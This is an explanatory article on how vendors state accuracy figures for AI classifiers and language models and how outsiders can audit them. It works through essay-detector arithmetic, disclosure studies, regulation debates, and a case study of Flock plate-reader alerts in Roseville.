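# Stated accuracy figures for deployed classifiers and language models, and how third parties can audit them

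## Accuracy figures, error rates and outside audits

An accuracy figure measures how often an artificial intelligence (AI) system gets a task right. An outside audit is a check on that figure, or on the company behind it, by someone who had no part in making or selling the system. Outside audits matter because most people who depend on an AI system, whether they bought it or are subject to its decisions, cannot see how it works and must rely on the vendor's claims about how well it performs.

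Vendors' accuracy claims vary a good deal. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups". *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the claim as an example of a company using an audit to gain credibility while leaving aside the legal trouble over where it got its photographs. Other vendors have given no accuracy figure. In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all offered software that labelled faces as male or female, but *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found no results on standard tests in their documentation.

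### Classifiers, language models and thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. It usually learns to do this from examples that people have labelled. It computes a score for each new input and flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Often the vendor sets the threshold. The three face services gave customers a label but didn't let them change the threshold. Buolamwini and Gebru objected that this prevented customers from choosing how to balance missed cases against false alarms.

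A language model takes a text prompt and generates a likely continuation, roughly as *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes it. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. A language model can also serve as a classifier, for example by answering whether a comment is abusive, and its answers are then right or wrong like any other classifier's. Open-ended work is harder to score, because someone has to decide what counts as an accurate summary before anyone can say that a model summarises contracts with 95% accuracy.

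Customers generally buy a system, meaning one or more models and the software around them. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a service that translates speech in one language into speech in another by chaining together speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis. A customer would learn little about the whole service from a good accuracy figure for the translation model alone.

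### The two-by-two table

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector of AI-written text. The example is invented. AI wrote 500 of the essays and students wrote the other 9,500. The detector flags 90% of the AI-written essays, and it wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. Every essay then falls into one of four cells:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
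| AI-written | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Human-written | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, here 95 of 9,500, or 1%. Both are calculated across a row, while precision is calculated down a column. Precision is the share of flagged essays that really were AI-written, here 450 of 545, or 83%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, here 450 plus 9,405 out of 10,000, or 98.6%.

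Precision matters to an accused student, and 83% precision means that roughly one accusation in six falls on someone who wrote the essay unaided. The accuracy figure hides this because the 9,405 honest essays that the detector passed make up most of its correct results. A detector that flagged nothing would get all 9,500 honest essays right and score 95% accuracy.

Precision also depends on something the vendor does not control. Prevalence is the share of true cases among everything the classifier examines, here 5%. The relation is

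$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

If a second university buys the same detector, but AI wrote only 50 of its 10,000 essays, the detector catches 45 of them and wrongly flags about 100 honest ones. Its precision drops to 31%, even though the software is the same and its accuracy rises slightly. Precision drops because there are a tenth as many AI-written essays to catch, while the number of honest essays that could be wrongly flagged has hardly changed.

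The threshold also affects the results. The last column below shows what happens if the first university raises it enough to lower sensitivity to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.1%.

| | First university | Second university | First university, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
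| AI-written essays caught | 450 | 45 | 350 |
| Honest students accused | 95 | about 100 | about 10 |
| Precision | 83% | 31% | 97% |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| Accuracy of flagging nothing | 95% | 99.5% | 95% |

Accuracy is nearly the same in all three columns, although the consequences for students differ greatly. At the second university, the detector is even less accurate than flagging no one. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are much more informative when quoted together at a known threshold, and a buyer who can estimate the local prevalence can calculate precision from them.

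Which error matters more depends on whose interests are considered. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of surveillance, where the people running the system may want it to miss as little as possible, while the people under surveillance may want it to raise as few false alarms as possible. The paper recommends publishing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized. Each rate is estimated from a sample, so it also needs a confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the test result.

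### Stated figures and guarantees

A stated figure is a published number for how well a named system does a named task under named conditions. "98% accurate" does not qualify because it omits the version, inputs and threshold. A stated figure for the invented detector might be that version 3, at its default threshold, flags 90% of AI-written and 1% of human-written undergraduate essays in English of more than 500 words. With those details, an outsider would know how to check whether the claim is true.

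American car manufacturers must disclose fuel economy, and the Environmental Protection Agency can audit the figure. Cen and Alur (2024) use this example in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* to argue for similar checks on AI.

A guarantee is a stated figure with a remedy, such as a refund or a penalty, if the system falls short. The detector's vendor might measure a false positive rate of 1% and promise to return the fee if an independent test on the university's own essays finds more than 2%. Many vendors prefer not to offer a guarantee. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that the Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. A vendor can advertise a figure on one page and disclaim it on another. A disclaimed figure still has some use for comparing products, but the buyer bears the whole loss if it turns out to be wrong.

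### Who does the checking

Industries that test physical products have settled terms for who performs a check. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three parties: the first is the supplier, the second is the purchaser or user, and the third is an independent body with no interest in the transaction between the other two.

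For the essay detector, a first-party check would be the vendor's own test. The vendor knows the system fully but has an interest in a good result. A second-party check would be the university's trial on essays whose origin it knows. That trial uses the right kind of essay, but many buyers lack the staff to run one, and each would have to repeat the work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a credible outside audit spares buyers this work, because many of them can rely on the same one.

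Writers on AI use the same auditing terms differently, which can mislead readers. If the vendor hires a consultancy to test the detector, Cen and Alur would call the consultancy an external auditor. They keep "third-party" for people the vendor did not hire, including regulators and journalists. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls contracted evaluation "second-party", the label that NIST gives to the buyer. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would call the consultancy a third party even though the company under audit pays it. They also note that work by academics and journalists, however revealing, does not conventionally count as an audit.

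A workable definition, close to NIST's, is that a third-party audit is a check against stated criteria by someone who did not build, sell or buy the system. This covers both a university researcher testing a published claim and a consultancy paid by the vendor, although a paid auditor may not meet NIST's condition of having no interest in the sale. Readers who see "independently audited" therefore still need to ask who chose the auditor and who paid.

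### Performance and procedures

The word "audit" also covers two different activities. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) distinguishes testing, which determines a product's characteristics by a specified method, from auditing, which assesses records and other information to see whether someone has met a set of requirements. By that usage, measuring a detector's false positive rate is a test.

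AI researchers tend to call both things audits. Mökander and colleagues distinguish governance audits, which examine the company, from audits of a model before release and audits of the applications people build on it. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) draws much the same lines, but would reserve "audit" for checks with some independence and use "evaluation" or "assurance" when a product team examines its own work. For checking a stated figure, the most exact term may be "verification", which Brundage and colleagues use for confirming whether a specific claim is true.

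The distinction matters in practice because companies can now buy a certificate for their procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, from leadership and planning to evaluation and improvement. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper that builds a further assessment on top of the standard, states that conformity does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes it as a management standard, not a technical specification for individual systems. The essay detector's vendor could hold the certificate legitimately and still sell a product that accuses one honest student in ten, because the auditor would have confirmed that the vendor has a process for evaluating its products, not that this product performs well.

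Procedures are still worth auditing. A test result describes a system on the day of the test, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the model, the software around it or the way people use it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. An audit of procedures can check whether the vendor retests after each update. Brundage and colleagues also argue that examining one component in isolation can give a false picture of the risk from the whole system. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, says an audit should at least be able to validate governance controls and claims about performance and limitations. According to Kim's *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), few existing resources cover both how a company builds a system and what the system then does.

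AI auditing also has few agreed criteria. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on auditing AI systems as integrated wholes. Fewer than 5% of the documents refer to an established standard or certification, over half do not specify who the auditor should be, and about two thirds are concepts or proposals. The review concludes that most of this work looks more like evaluation than formal auditing. A vendor's stated figure gives auditors a criterion for one narrow question, whether the system performs as claimed.

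### Where the practice came from

Most of these ideas are older than AI and came into the field in quick succession around 2018. The products described below have long since changed, so the figures don't apply to current versions.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes *Gender Shades* as the first audit of commercial face analysis for differences in performance by gender and skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and see outputs. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, had a dermatologist decide the final skin-type labels, and ran the portraits through three commercial services. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but the services misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

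Picture quality could also have explained the pattern, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. To check, the two researchers looked at only the South African members, whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors in that subset were on darker-skinned women.

Raji and Buolamwini reused the first audit's test set in August 2018. All three companies named in that audit had released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the same group, respectively. This suggests that publicity prompted the three named companies to improve, but without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell how much those two had improved without it.

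Although NIST is independent of the vendors and had tested face-recognition products for years, Raji and colleagues report that its regular vendor test did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. The test therefore missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

Two proposals from 2018 addressed the missing documentation. One, by Arnold and colleagues at IBM, borrowed the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer attests that its own product meets a standard. Carnahan and Phelps say that such declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls back them up. The IBM group saw a particular need for trust in credit, court and medical decisions, which hardly meet the first condition. The group recognized the weakness of letting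 suppliers assess their own products, and wanted common standards to fix the metrics and test conditions. They thought that with precise enough specifications, customers could reproduce the results themselves and the industry could avoid the burden of compulsory third-party testing.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record for a released model. It lists the model's intended use, performance measures, decision threshold, and results for separate groups of people, with confidence intervals where possible. Their sample card for a smile detector lists four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 and includes a warning against using the detector to judge emotion. They acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who fill it in, and named third-party audits among the tools that should complement it. Developers of the most capable models now publish longer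 documents of this type, called system cards. Brundage and colleagues find that system cards frequently cite outside benchmarks and findings, some of them from evaluators with access to non-public information.

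## Deciding whether vendors should have to state a figure

Model cards and supplier's declarations were voluntary, so a vendor with a poor result could leave it out. Governments and large buyers could instead make a stated figure a condition of sale. The effect would depend on how many vendors already publish one.

### How often figures are missing

*A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (David Brundage, 2026) examined 71 AI products marketed to veterinarians in North America. (He is not the Brundage of *Frontier AI Auditing*.) In November 2025 he archived the vendors' websites and scored each product on its disclosure of 25 items, such as the size of the training set, error rates and known failures. For 45 products (63%), he found none of the 25.

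That 63% covers much more than validation data, so the share of products without a performance figure must be higher. Measures such as sensitivity were reported for seven of the 19 imaging products and one of the 47 products that write or summarise text. Even if they were also reported for all five remaining products, 58 of the 71 (82%) would have none.

Brundage did the scoring alone, though, and his criteria were strict. He counted only what a buyer could read without contacting the vendor, and gave no credit for a percentage without a sample size, a confidence interval or a citation. Some of the 45 vendors may still advertise a number, or show test results to serious customers.

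Vendors often leave the figure out even when a customer asks for it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, uses a form to ask vendors how they measure performance and what their current results are. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, read 39 completed forms and found no performance results in 21. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure but gave no number. The results vendors did give were hard to interpret. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none had used a public dataset.

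Public records for medical devices have similar gaps, even though the devices go through a regulator. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. They found sensitivity in 24% of the summaries, specificity (the share of non-cases that a device correctly rules out) in 22%, and accuracy in 4.8%. Some of the devices are scanners with AI features, for which sensitivity may not be the right measure, and the FDA may have seen results that the summaries omit. Reporting was little better for more recent devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that complete sensitivity and specificity were disclosed for fewer than a fifth of the 168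 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024.

### The case for a requirement

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, but the reasoning also applies to software. Suppose half the essay detectors on sale are good and worth $100 each to a university, and half are bad and worth $20. A university that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60. If a good detector costs $70 to supply, its maker loses money and leaves the market, even though the detector is worth $30 more to a university than it costs to supply. Universities then expect only bad detectors and offer no more than $20.

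Makers of good products have a reason to publish figures even when the law doesn't require it, so Akerlof's argument doesn't settle whether the law should. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1981. The best vendor discloses, the next best then discloses to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Vetology, a veterinary imaging company, is behaving roughly as they predicted. It publishes eleven measures for each of its classifiers, and its chief technology officer said that, as far as the company could tell, no competitor did the same.

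The chain breaks if buyers don't treat a missing figure as a bad sign. It seems that many don't, since vendors state no figure for 45 of 71 veterinary products that are still on the market. Some buyers aren't looking for figures. A finance specialist in a US city who spoke to Kuehnert and colleagues expressed no interest in how the AI worked, only in whether it solved the problem.

Even a well-informed buyer may not care much about errors that fall on other people. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had cheated in English exams for British visas. ETS classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, lacked the expertise to check these results but started cancelling visas anyway. Experts on the two sides of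 the dispute later put the error rate between 1% and 30%. If that means the share of "invalid" verdicts that were wrong, there were between about 340 and 10,200 wrong verdicts. Of the 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, only a fraction of them by disproving the accusation. The students, who had no part in choosing the system, had no agreed error rate to cite when challenging its results.

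In the same paper, Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that many deployed systems fail at their basic task. They started from a database of more than 800 incidents and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed. They attributed the failures to impossible tasks, bad engineering, conditions that the developers hadn't planned for, and false or exaggerated claims. ScaleFactor, for example, sold AI accounting software to small businesses while accountants did most of the work by hand. Raji and colleagues conclude that developers should have to assess and report how well a system works before any mass deployment.

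A collection of failures shows how systems go wrong but not how often, since nobody counted the systems that worked. This collection also ends before the current generation of language models. Some of its cases suggest that accuracy figures have limited use. Software meant to recognise criminals by their faces could agree with police records 90% of the time and still reveal nothing about who commits crimes. New York's transit authority reportedly found a 100% error rate in a face-recognition pilot but went ahead with the programme.

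### Drugs and fuel economy

Lin and colleagues point out that AI devices, unlike drugs, have no predefined standards for reporting efficacy and safety. Only six of the 691 summaries cited a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes. The FDA cleared 97% of the devices through a route in which the maker shows "substantial equivalence" to a product already on the market. A later count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for 34 of the devices.

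The drug comparison has two weaknesses as an argument for stated figures. First, a drug's molecule stays the same after the trial, but a vendor can replace a model overnight, so a three-year trial might evaluate software that nobody uses by the time it ends. Second, drug regulators assess whether patients get better and can keep a drug off the market if they don't. A model that reads scans could have excellent sensitivity without ever changing a patient's treatment. A duty to state a figure is more like the requirement to put a leaflet in a drug's packet than the requirement to get the drug approved.

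The fuel-economy label that Cen and Alur point to is a better match, because the law requires a number and leaves the choice to the buyer. Checking that number is practical partly because a laboratory can run any car on rollers through the same sequence of speeds. Contract summarisers have no equivalent standard test. Mileage also varies with the driver, but a single stated figure would have hidden the essay detector's steep loss of precision at the second university.

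Ignoring an accuracy figure can also harm people other than the buyer. A driver who ignores the fuel label pays for the extra petrol, but when a university ignores a false positive rate, honest students suffer the consequences. A label works through the buyer's self-interest, so where buyers don't suffer from the errors, someone else has to be able to use the figure, such as a regulator, a court or a student preparing an appeal.

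### Objections to a requirement

One vendor answered the GovAI form's question about poor operating conditions by saying that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". This is partly right. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that some faults appear only in real use, so even an informative test can't support firm statements about a product. But a figure is still useful if the vendor states the conditions under which it was measured. If the detector's vendor says it tested only on essays by native English speakers, a university with many foreign students knows to try the detector on essays by non-native speakers before buying. A vendor that can't name any setting in which it has measured its product has little basis for recommending it for every use.

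General-purpose models are a harder case because they have no single task to measure. Schwartz and Brookman (2023), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, want mandatory independent testing of high-risk AI, including for accuracy. But they say it is unclear what "accuracy" would mean when someone asks a chatbot for something subjective or creative, and that ChatGPT often answers the same prompt differently.

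Many customers buy a tool for a specific task, such as checking building-permit applications, and its seller can measure how accurately it does that task. One accuracy figure for a whole chatbot would make little sense. If a tool's answers vary, a tester can ask each question many times and report how often the answer is right. Some sellers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they built on another company's model and couldn't find out what data it had learned from, but they can measure their own product's error rate without knowing that.

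Another worry is that once sales depend on a number, vendors will work on the number instead of the product, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. If the law required only a false positive rate, the detector's vendor could raise the threshold until the software flagged nothing, and then truthfully report 0%. Vendors allowed to pick the measure can pick an uninformative one. Asked about performance, one GovAI vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which doesn't measure whether the reports were correct. Rules can limit the problem by fixing the measures in advance, requiring both error rates at the same threshold, and having someone test the product on cases the vendor hasn't seen. Under those conditions a target can lead vendors to improve their products, as the face-analysis companies' improvement after *Gender Shades* suggests.

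Clinicians can also trust precise numbers too much. David Brundage describes imaging vendors that cite a peer-reviewed study of one narrow task, such as detecting fluid around the lungs, while selling a platform they say can identify dozens of other conditions. A clinician may assume that the evidence covers them all. Brundage still wants more figures because he thinks clinicians without any are more likely to accept the software's output uncritically. His study didn't test that, and a misleading figure may well be worse than none. Vendors should publish a separate figure for each condition, with a confidence interval. Only three of the 19 imaging products in his sample, and none of the 47 text products, came with confidence intervals.

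Vendors worry about competitors and lawsuits. One complained to Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that rivals can use freedom-of-information law to obtain whatever a vendor tells a public agency. But vendors wanted to keep their methods secret, such as prompts and fine-tuning, and an error rate reveals very little about them.

Fear of liability is a more serious objection. A vendor that publishes "92% sensitivity" gives a disappointed customer a specific claim to sue over, while a rival that promises "high accuracy" takes less of a risk. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts candid vendors at a disadvantage. Requiring every vendor to state a figure would remove that disadvantage, although vendors would still want to measure themselves as favourably as possible. Kuehnert and colleagues doubt that self-disclosure alone can support serious evaluation. They urge policymakers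 to be wary of relying on it, even where it is compulsory, and recommend combining it with independent audits, pilots and testing.

### An American requirement and its repeal

The United States has tried compulsory disclosure in health care and is about to stop. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including how its developer validated it and how well it performs. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) issued a rule that ends the requirement on December 28.

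ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and increase competition. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the decision, summarises the specific reasons given for it: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. The government expects to save $1.55 billion, but that estimate covers the whole rule, which also removes 14 unrelated certification criteria.

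A large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device review, and that a hospital will now get the information only if it asks for it in the contract.

The opponents have the stronger argument about whether anyone reads the information. Doctors seldom open a document on a night shift, but purchasing committees may still have read it. The opponents' argument about results is weaker, because the blog post gives no example of a hospital that used the information to choose a better tool. The requirement will have lasted less than two years, which is a short time to find out whether it improves hospitals' choices.

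### Partial requirements

When NTIA asked for comments on AI accountability, the American Legislative Exchange Council preferred voluntary codes and industry standards to regulation. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, both called voluntary measures insufficient. NTIA recommended compulsory audits only for designated high-risk systems, much as Consumer Reports had. It conceded that it is hard to designate a system as high-risk without knowing how people will use it. That debate was about audits, but an auditor can validate a vendor's performance claim only if the vendor has made one.

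The Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance's *AI Provider Information Framework for Veterinary Practice* (2026), a draft of voluntary good practice, shows how a sliding scale might work by sorting tools into three levels of risk. A vendor of appointment-booking software would give only a brief account of its accuracy. A vendor of a diagnostic tool would report sensitivity, specificity and precision, along with the prevalence and the animal population in its tests. The draft acknowledges that peer review is slow and expensive for small companies, and treats this as a reason to weigh their evidence fairly but not to let them disclose less. Its weakness is that vendors propose their own risk level and leave the veterinary practice to check it, so a vendor could provide less evidence by describing a diagnostic tool as mere "decision support".

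Another option is to require a figure for each use instead of one for each product. Vetology already publishes sensitivity, specificity and sample size for each condition, according to a company announcement in Goodnewsforpets, *Vetology AI Becomes First Veterinary Imaging AI Company to Publicly Release Comprehensive*. This approach works for general-purpose models and for products whose studies cover only one of their many functions. However, it requires much more testing. A product that detects 50 conditions needs 50 sets of test cases, and for rare diseases there may be too few cases to estimate accuracy reliably.

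The lightest requirement would let a vendor state "not tested" instead of publishing a figure. The veterinary draft comes close to this, since it calls for vendors to disclose whether any independent review has taken place. Even a small company could comply with little effort or expense. At present, disclosure is voluntary, so a buyer who finds no figure can't tell whether the vendor never ran a test or ran one and disliked the result. The requirement would address this because a vendor with a bad result would have to either publish it or lie about having tested.

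A vendor could still avoid disclosing bad results by never testing. That may be tolerable for appointment-booking software, but not for software that leads a government to cancel visas. For software like that, vendors would need a duty to measure performance as well as disclose it.

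## Writing a figure that can be checked

Requiring vendors to publish an accuracy figure does little good if nobody outside the company can test it. A typical claim is "98% accurate", which is how the American company Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text until the Federal Trade Commission intervened. Anyone testing such a claim would have to guess the conditions it leaves out, and the vendor could answer a bad result by saying the tester had guessed wrong.

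### What the claim has to name

The vendor of the invented essay detector could replace "98% accurate" with this:

> In March 2026 we tested version 3.2 at its default threshold of 0.8. It flagged 450 of 500 AI-written essays (90%; 95% confidence interval 87% to 92%) and 40 of 4,000 student-written essays (1%; 0.7% to 1.4%). The essays were undergraduate work in English, 500 to 3,000 words long. The student essays date from 2019. Three chatbots, named in the appendix, wrote the AI essays in answer to the same questions, and nobody edited them. Of 800 essays by students writing in a second language, the detector wrongly flagged 24 (3%).

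The detector still gets 98% of the essays right (4,410 of 4,500), but a reader can now see how much that figure depends on the vendor's mix of essays. With 500 essays of each kind, the same two error rates would give an accuracy of 94.5%. A reader can also work out that the detector wrongly flagged 16 of the other 3,200 student essays, or 0.5%, so a student writing in a second language is six times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

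Each item in the claim closes off a way to mislead:

| The claim must name | What a vendor could do if it didn't |
|---|---|
| Task | Imply that a detector of wholly AI-written essays also catches essays that a chatbot merely polished |
| Population | Test on long undergraduate essays and sell to schools whose pupils write short ones |
| Threshold | Quote sensitivity at one setting and the false positive rate at another |
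| Metric | Pick whichever of accuracy, sensitivity and precision looks best |
| How the tester decided the right answer | Count an essay as AI-written because another detector flagged it |
| Results for subgroups | Average away a high error rate for one group of people |
| Confidence interval | Present ten right answers out of ten as "100%" |
| Version and settings | Attach an old result to new software |
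| Date | Go on quoting a test that predates the chatbots students now use |

Mitchell and colleagues asked for most of these items in their model card. Deciding what counts as the right answer often takes the most thought. Nobody can tell for certain who wrote an essay by reading it, so the vendor in the example used student essays from 2019, before chatbots could write passable coursework. The "student-written" label is therefore close to certain, but those essays are old and cover old topics. The "AI-written" label covers only essays that came straight from a chatbot, so a university worried about students rewriting a chatbot's draft can see from the claim that the vendor hasn't tested for that. When people have to judge the right answer, the claim should include who they were and how often they disagreed.

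A claim this long won't fit in an advertisement. The vendor could put the two error rates on its home page and link to the full claim, provided the short version names the same test.

### Plate readers in Roseville

Flock Safety, an American company that leases roadside cameras to police forces and other customers, has published one figure in nearly this form. *Assessing the Accuracy of Computer Vision Methods for Traffic Data Collection* reports 96% accuracy at counting vehicles. It gives the date of the test (June 12, 2025) and the three hours of the day it covered, in low light, at midday and at dusk. Several trained people reviewed the video to establish the true count. The figure can still leave out some errors, because the study compared totals for 15-minute and hourly periods, in which a missed car can cancel out a car counted twice.

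Flock's accuracy figures for reading licence plates are much harder to establish. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that the company has claimed accuracy from 93% to 99% at various times. Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*, which quotes a Business Insider investigation, gives Flock's figure as more than 96% of characters in optimal conditions. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), from a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, gives Flock's figure as 93 of every 100 plates that pass.

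Characters and plates are different units. A camera reads a seven-character plate correctly only if it gets all seven characters right. If each character independently has a 96% chance, the whole plate has a chance of

$$0.96^7 \approx 0.75$$

as the communications firm Red Banyan points out in *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?* To get 93% of plates right on the same assumption, a camera would need to read about 99% of characters correctly, so "93%" and "99%" could both describe the same camera. Real errors aren't independent, since a dirty or blurred plate is likely to produce several at once, and this raises the share of plates without any. But if 96% of characters and 93% of plates were both exact, the average misread plate would have four of its seven characters wrong. Perhaps "more than 96%" means a good deal more, or perhaps the two figures come from different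 tests. Red Banyan notes that Flock hasn't published its method.

It is also unclear whether the camera misreads the other seven plates in 100 or misses them. When a camera misses a stolen car, police get no alert, but when it misreads an innocent driver's plate, they may get a false one. "Optimal conditions" leaves out a lot. Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* advises buyers to test cameras by day and night, in different weather, in glare, at varying vehicle speeds and on different types of plate. A published figure should cover the same conditions.

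Flock's software compares each license plate it reads with a "hot list" of plates linked to stolen cars and serious crimes, and alerts the police if it finds a match. Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024. They reported that the cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71%) and matched it correctly in the other 416.

The 93% and the 71% can both be true. The following numbers are invented, and they take the view least favourable to Flock, that all seven of the other plates are misreads:

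- Cameras read a million plates, of which 200 are wanted.
- The cameras misread 7% of all plates, or 70,000.
- One misread in 150 happens to match a plate on the hot list.

The cameras correctly read 93% of the 200 wanted plates, which gives 186 true alerts. If one in 150 of the 70,000 misreads triggers an alert, they add about 467 false ones. Roughly 71% of the alerts (467 of 653) are therefore false, even though the cameras read 93% of plates correctly. The one-in-150 ratio is a guess that fits Roseville's result, not a measurement.

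An advertiser could get a more flattering number from the same example. The software makes a million decisions about whether to send an alert and gets 481 wrong, made up of 467 false alerts and 14 wanted plates that it failed to recognise. Its accuracy is therefore 99.95%, and its false positive rate is below one in 2,000. But its precision is only about 29%, because wanted cars are so rare, as AI-written essays were at the second university. A police officer who receives an alert needs to know the precision, and none of Flock's figures for plates or characters gives it.

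Precision also depends on how closely a plate has to match an entry on the hot list. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) describes a car journalist driving a Range Rover with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM while police were looking for 34 03 DTM. Someone had recorded the stolen plate as 34 DTM, without the small middle digits, and the camera also omitted the small digits on the journalist's plate, so the software found a match. According to an explanation quoted in the post, Flock would have sent the alert even if it had read the 10, because police like to hear about partial matches.

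The matching rule thus works as a threshold. If a stricter rule let only one misread in 1,500 match the hot list and lost no true alerts, false alerts in the invented example would fall to about 47 and precision would rise to 80%, although the cameras would read plates no better. In practice, a stricter rule would lose some true alerts, because police sometimes know only part of a plate. A vendor that states a precision therefore has to state the matching rule too.

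Flock blames Roseville's result partly on what it calls a "particularly unique deployment". The city had asked for cameras that photograph only the backs of vehicles, to avoid capturing faces. The cameras also sat higher and farther from traffic than Flock usually recommends, and the hardware was older. These conditions could well cause more misreads, which is a good reason not to apply the 71% to other cities. They also mean that Flock's general figure didn't describe Roseville's installation. If Flock had stated its figure for a named camera model within a given height and distance, the city would have known that its installation fell outside the test.

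Flock says performance in Roseville has improved significantly, but the police department disputes this. Red Banyan reports that in April 2025 a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong. One bad week doesn't rule out some improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with a large improvement by then. Some of the errors were repeats. The software kept reading the 9 on one man's plate as an 8 and sent at least six false alerts about his car. The 1,011 misreads may therefore involve far fewer drivers, so a careful claim would include counts of both alerts and vehicles.

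Flock publishes one figure about alerts. Its website says that police flag only nine in a million as inaccurate, a claim that Security Management's *Clocking Flock* could not verify. The weak point is how Flock decides which alerts were right. If an officer sees that an alert is wrong but doesn't report it, the alert presumably counts as accurate. Roseville's figure comes from the police department's own analysis of its alerts. The two figures are so far apart that they almost certainly measure different things.

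### Where the system ends

A license plate reader can read a plate correctly and still trigger a wrong alert. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts that Los Angeles police received in August and September 2025. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the hot list but later found that the car had never been stolen or was already back with its owner. The review points to records that agencies hadn't updated in time. Police recovered 337 stolen vehicles through alerts in the same two months.

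News outlets turned these numbers into an error rate and attributed it to the wrong company. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gave Flock's cameras a 32.3% error rate, which is the 161 false alerts divided by 498, the sum of those alerts and the 337 recoveries. The audit's text doesn't include this rate, and the alerts came from Axon cameras inside police cars.

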